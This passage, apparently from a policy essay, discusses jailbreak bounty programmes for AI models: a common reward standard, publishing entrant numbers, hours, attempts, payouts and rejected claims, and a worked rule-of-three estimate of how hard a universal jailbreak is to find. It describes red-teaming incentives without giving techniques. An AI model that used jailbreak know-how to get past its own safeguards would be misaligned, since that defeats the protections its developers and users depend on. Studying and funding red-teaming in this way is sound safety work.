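Such a body would also make rewards easier to interpret. Today two developers can offer the same $25,000 for tasks of different difficulty, judged by different hidden standards. With one standard and one fund, a difference in what finders charge for two models would be evidence about how hard each model is to jailbreak. With open reporting, however, somebody would have to read the bad submissions, and the body's store of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves.

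### Publishing entrants, hours, attempts and payouts

Developers could settle much of the disagreement about what these rewards mean by publishing the number of participants in every programme, the hours they worked, the attempts they made and the amount the developer paid. Anthropic and HackerOne published all four figures for the week-long demonstration in 2025 without giving away a working jailbreak. Developers should also publish the number of claims they rejected, since a prize can go unclaimed because the grading is strict.

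Suppose OpenAI announced that nobody had won the $50,000. If 200 people had spent a total of 4,000 hours trying, the rule of thumb for events that haven't happened yet would put the average time needed to find a universal jailbreak above roughly 1,300 hours, or $130,000 of labour at $100 an hour. If only five people had tried, for a total of 40 hours, the same announcement would support a minimum of about $1,300.
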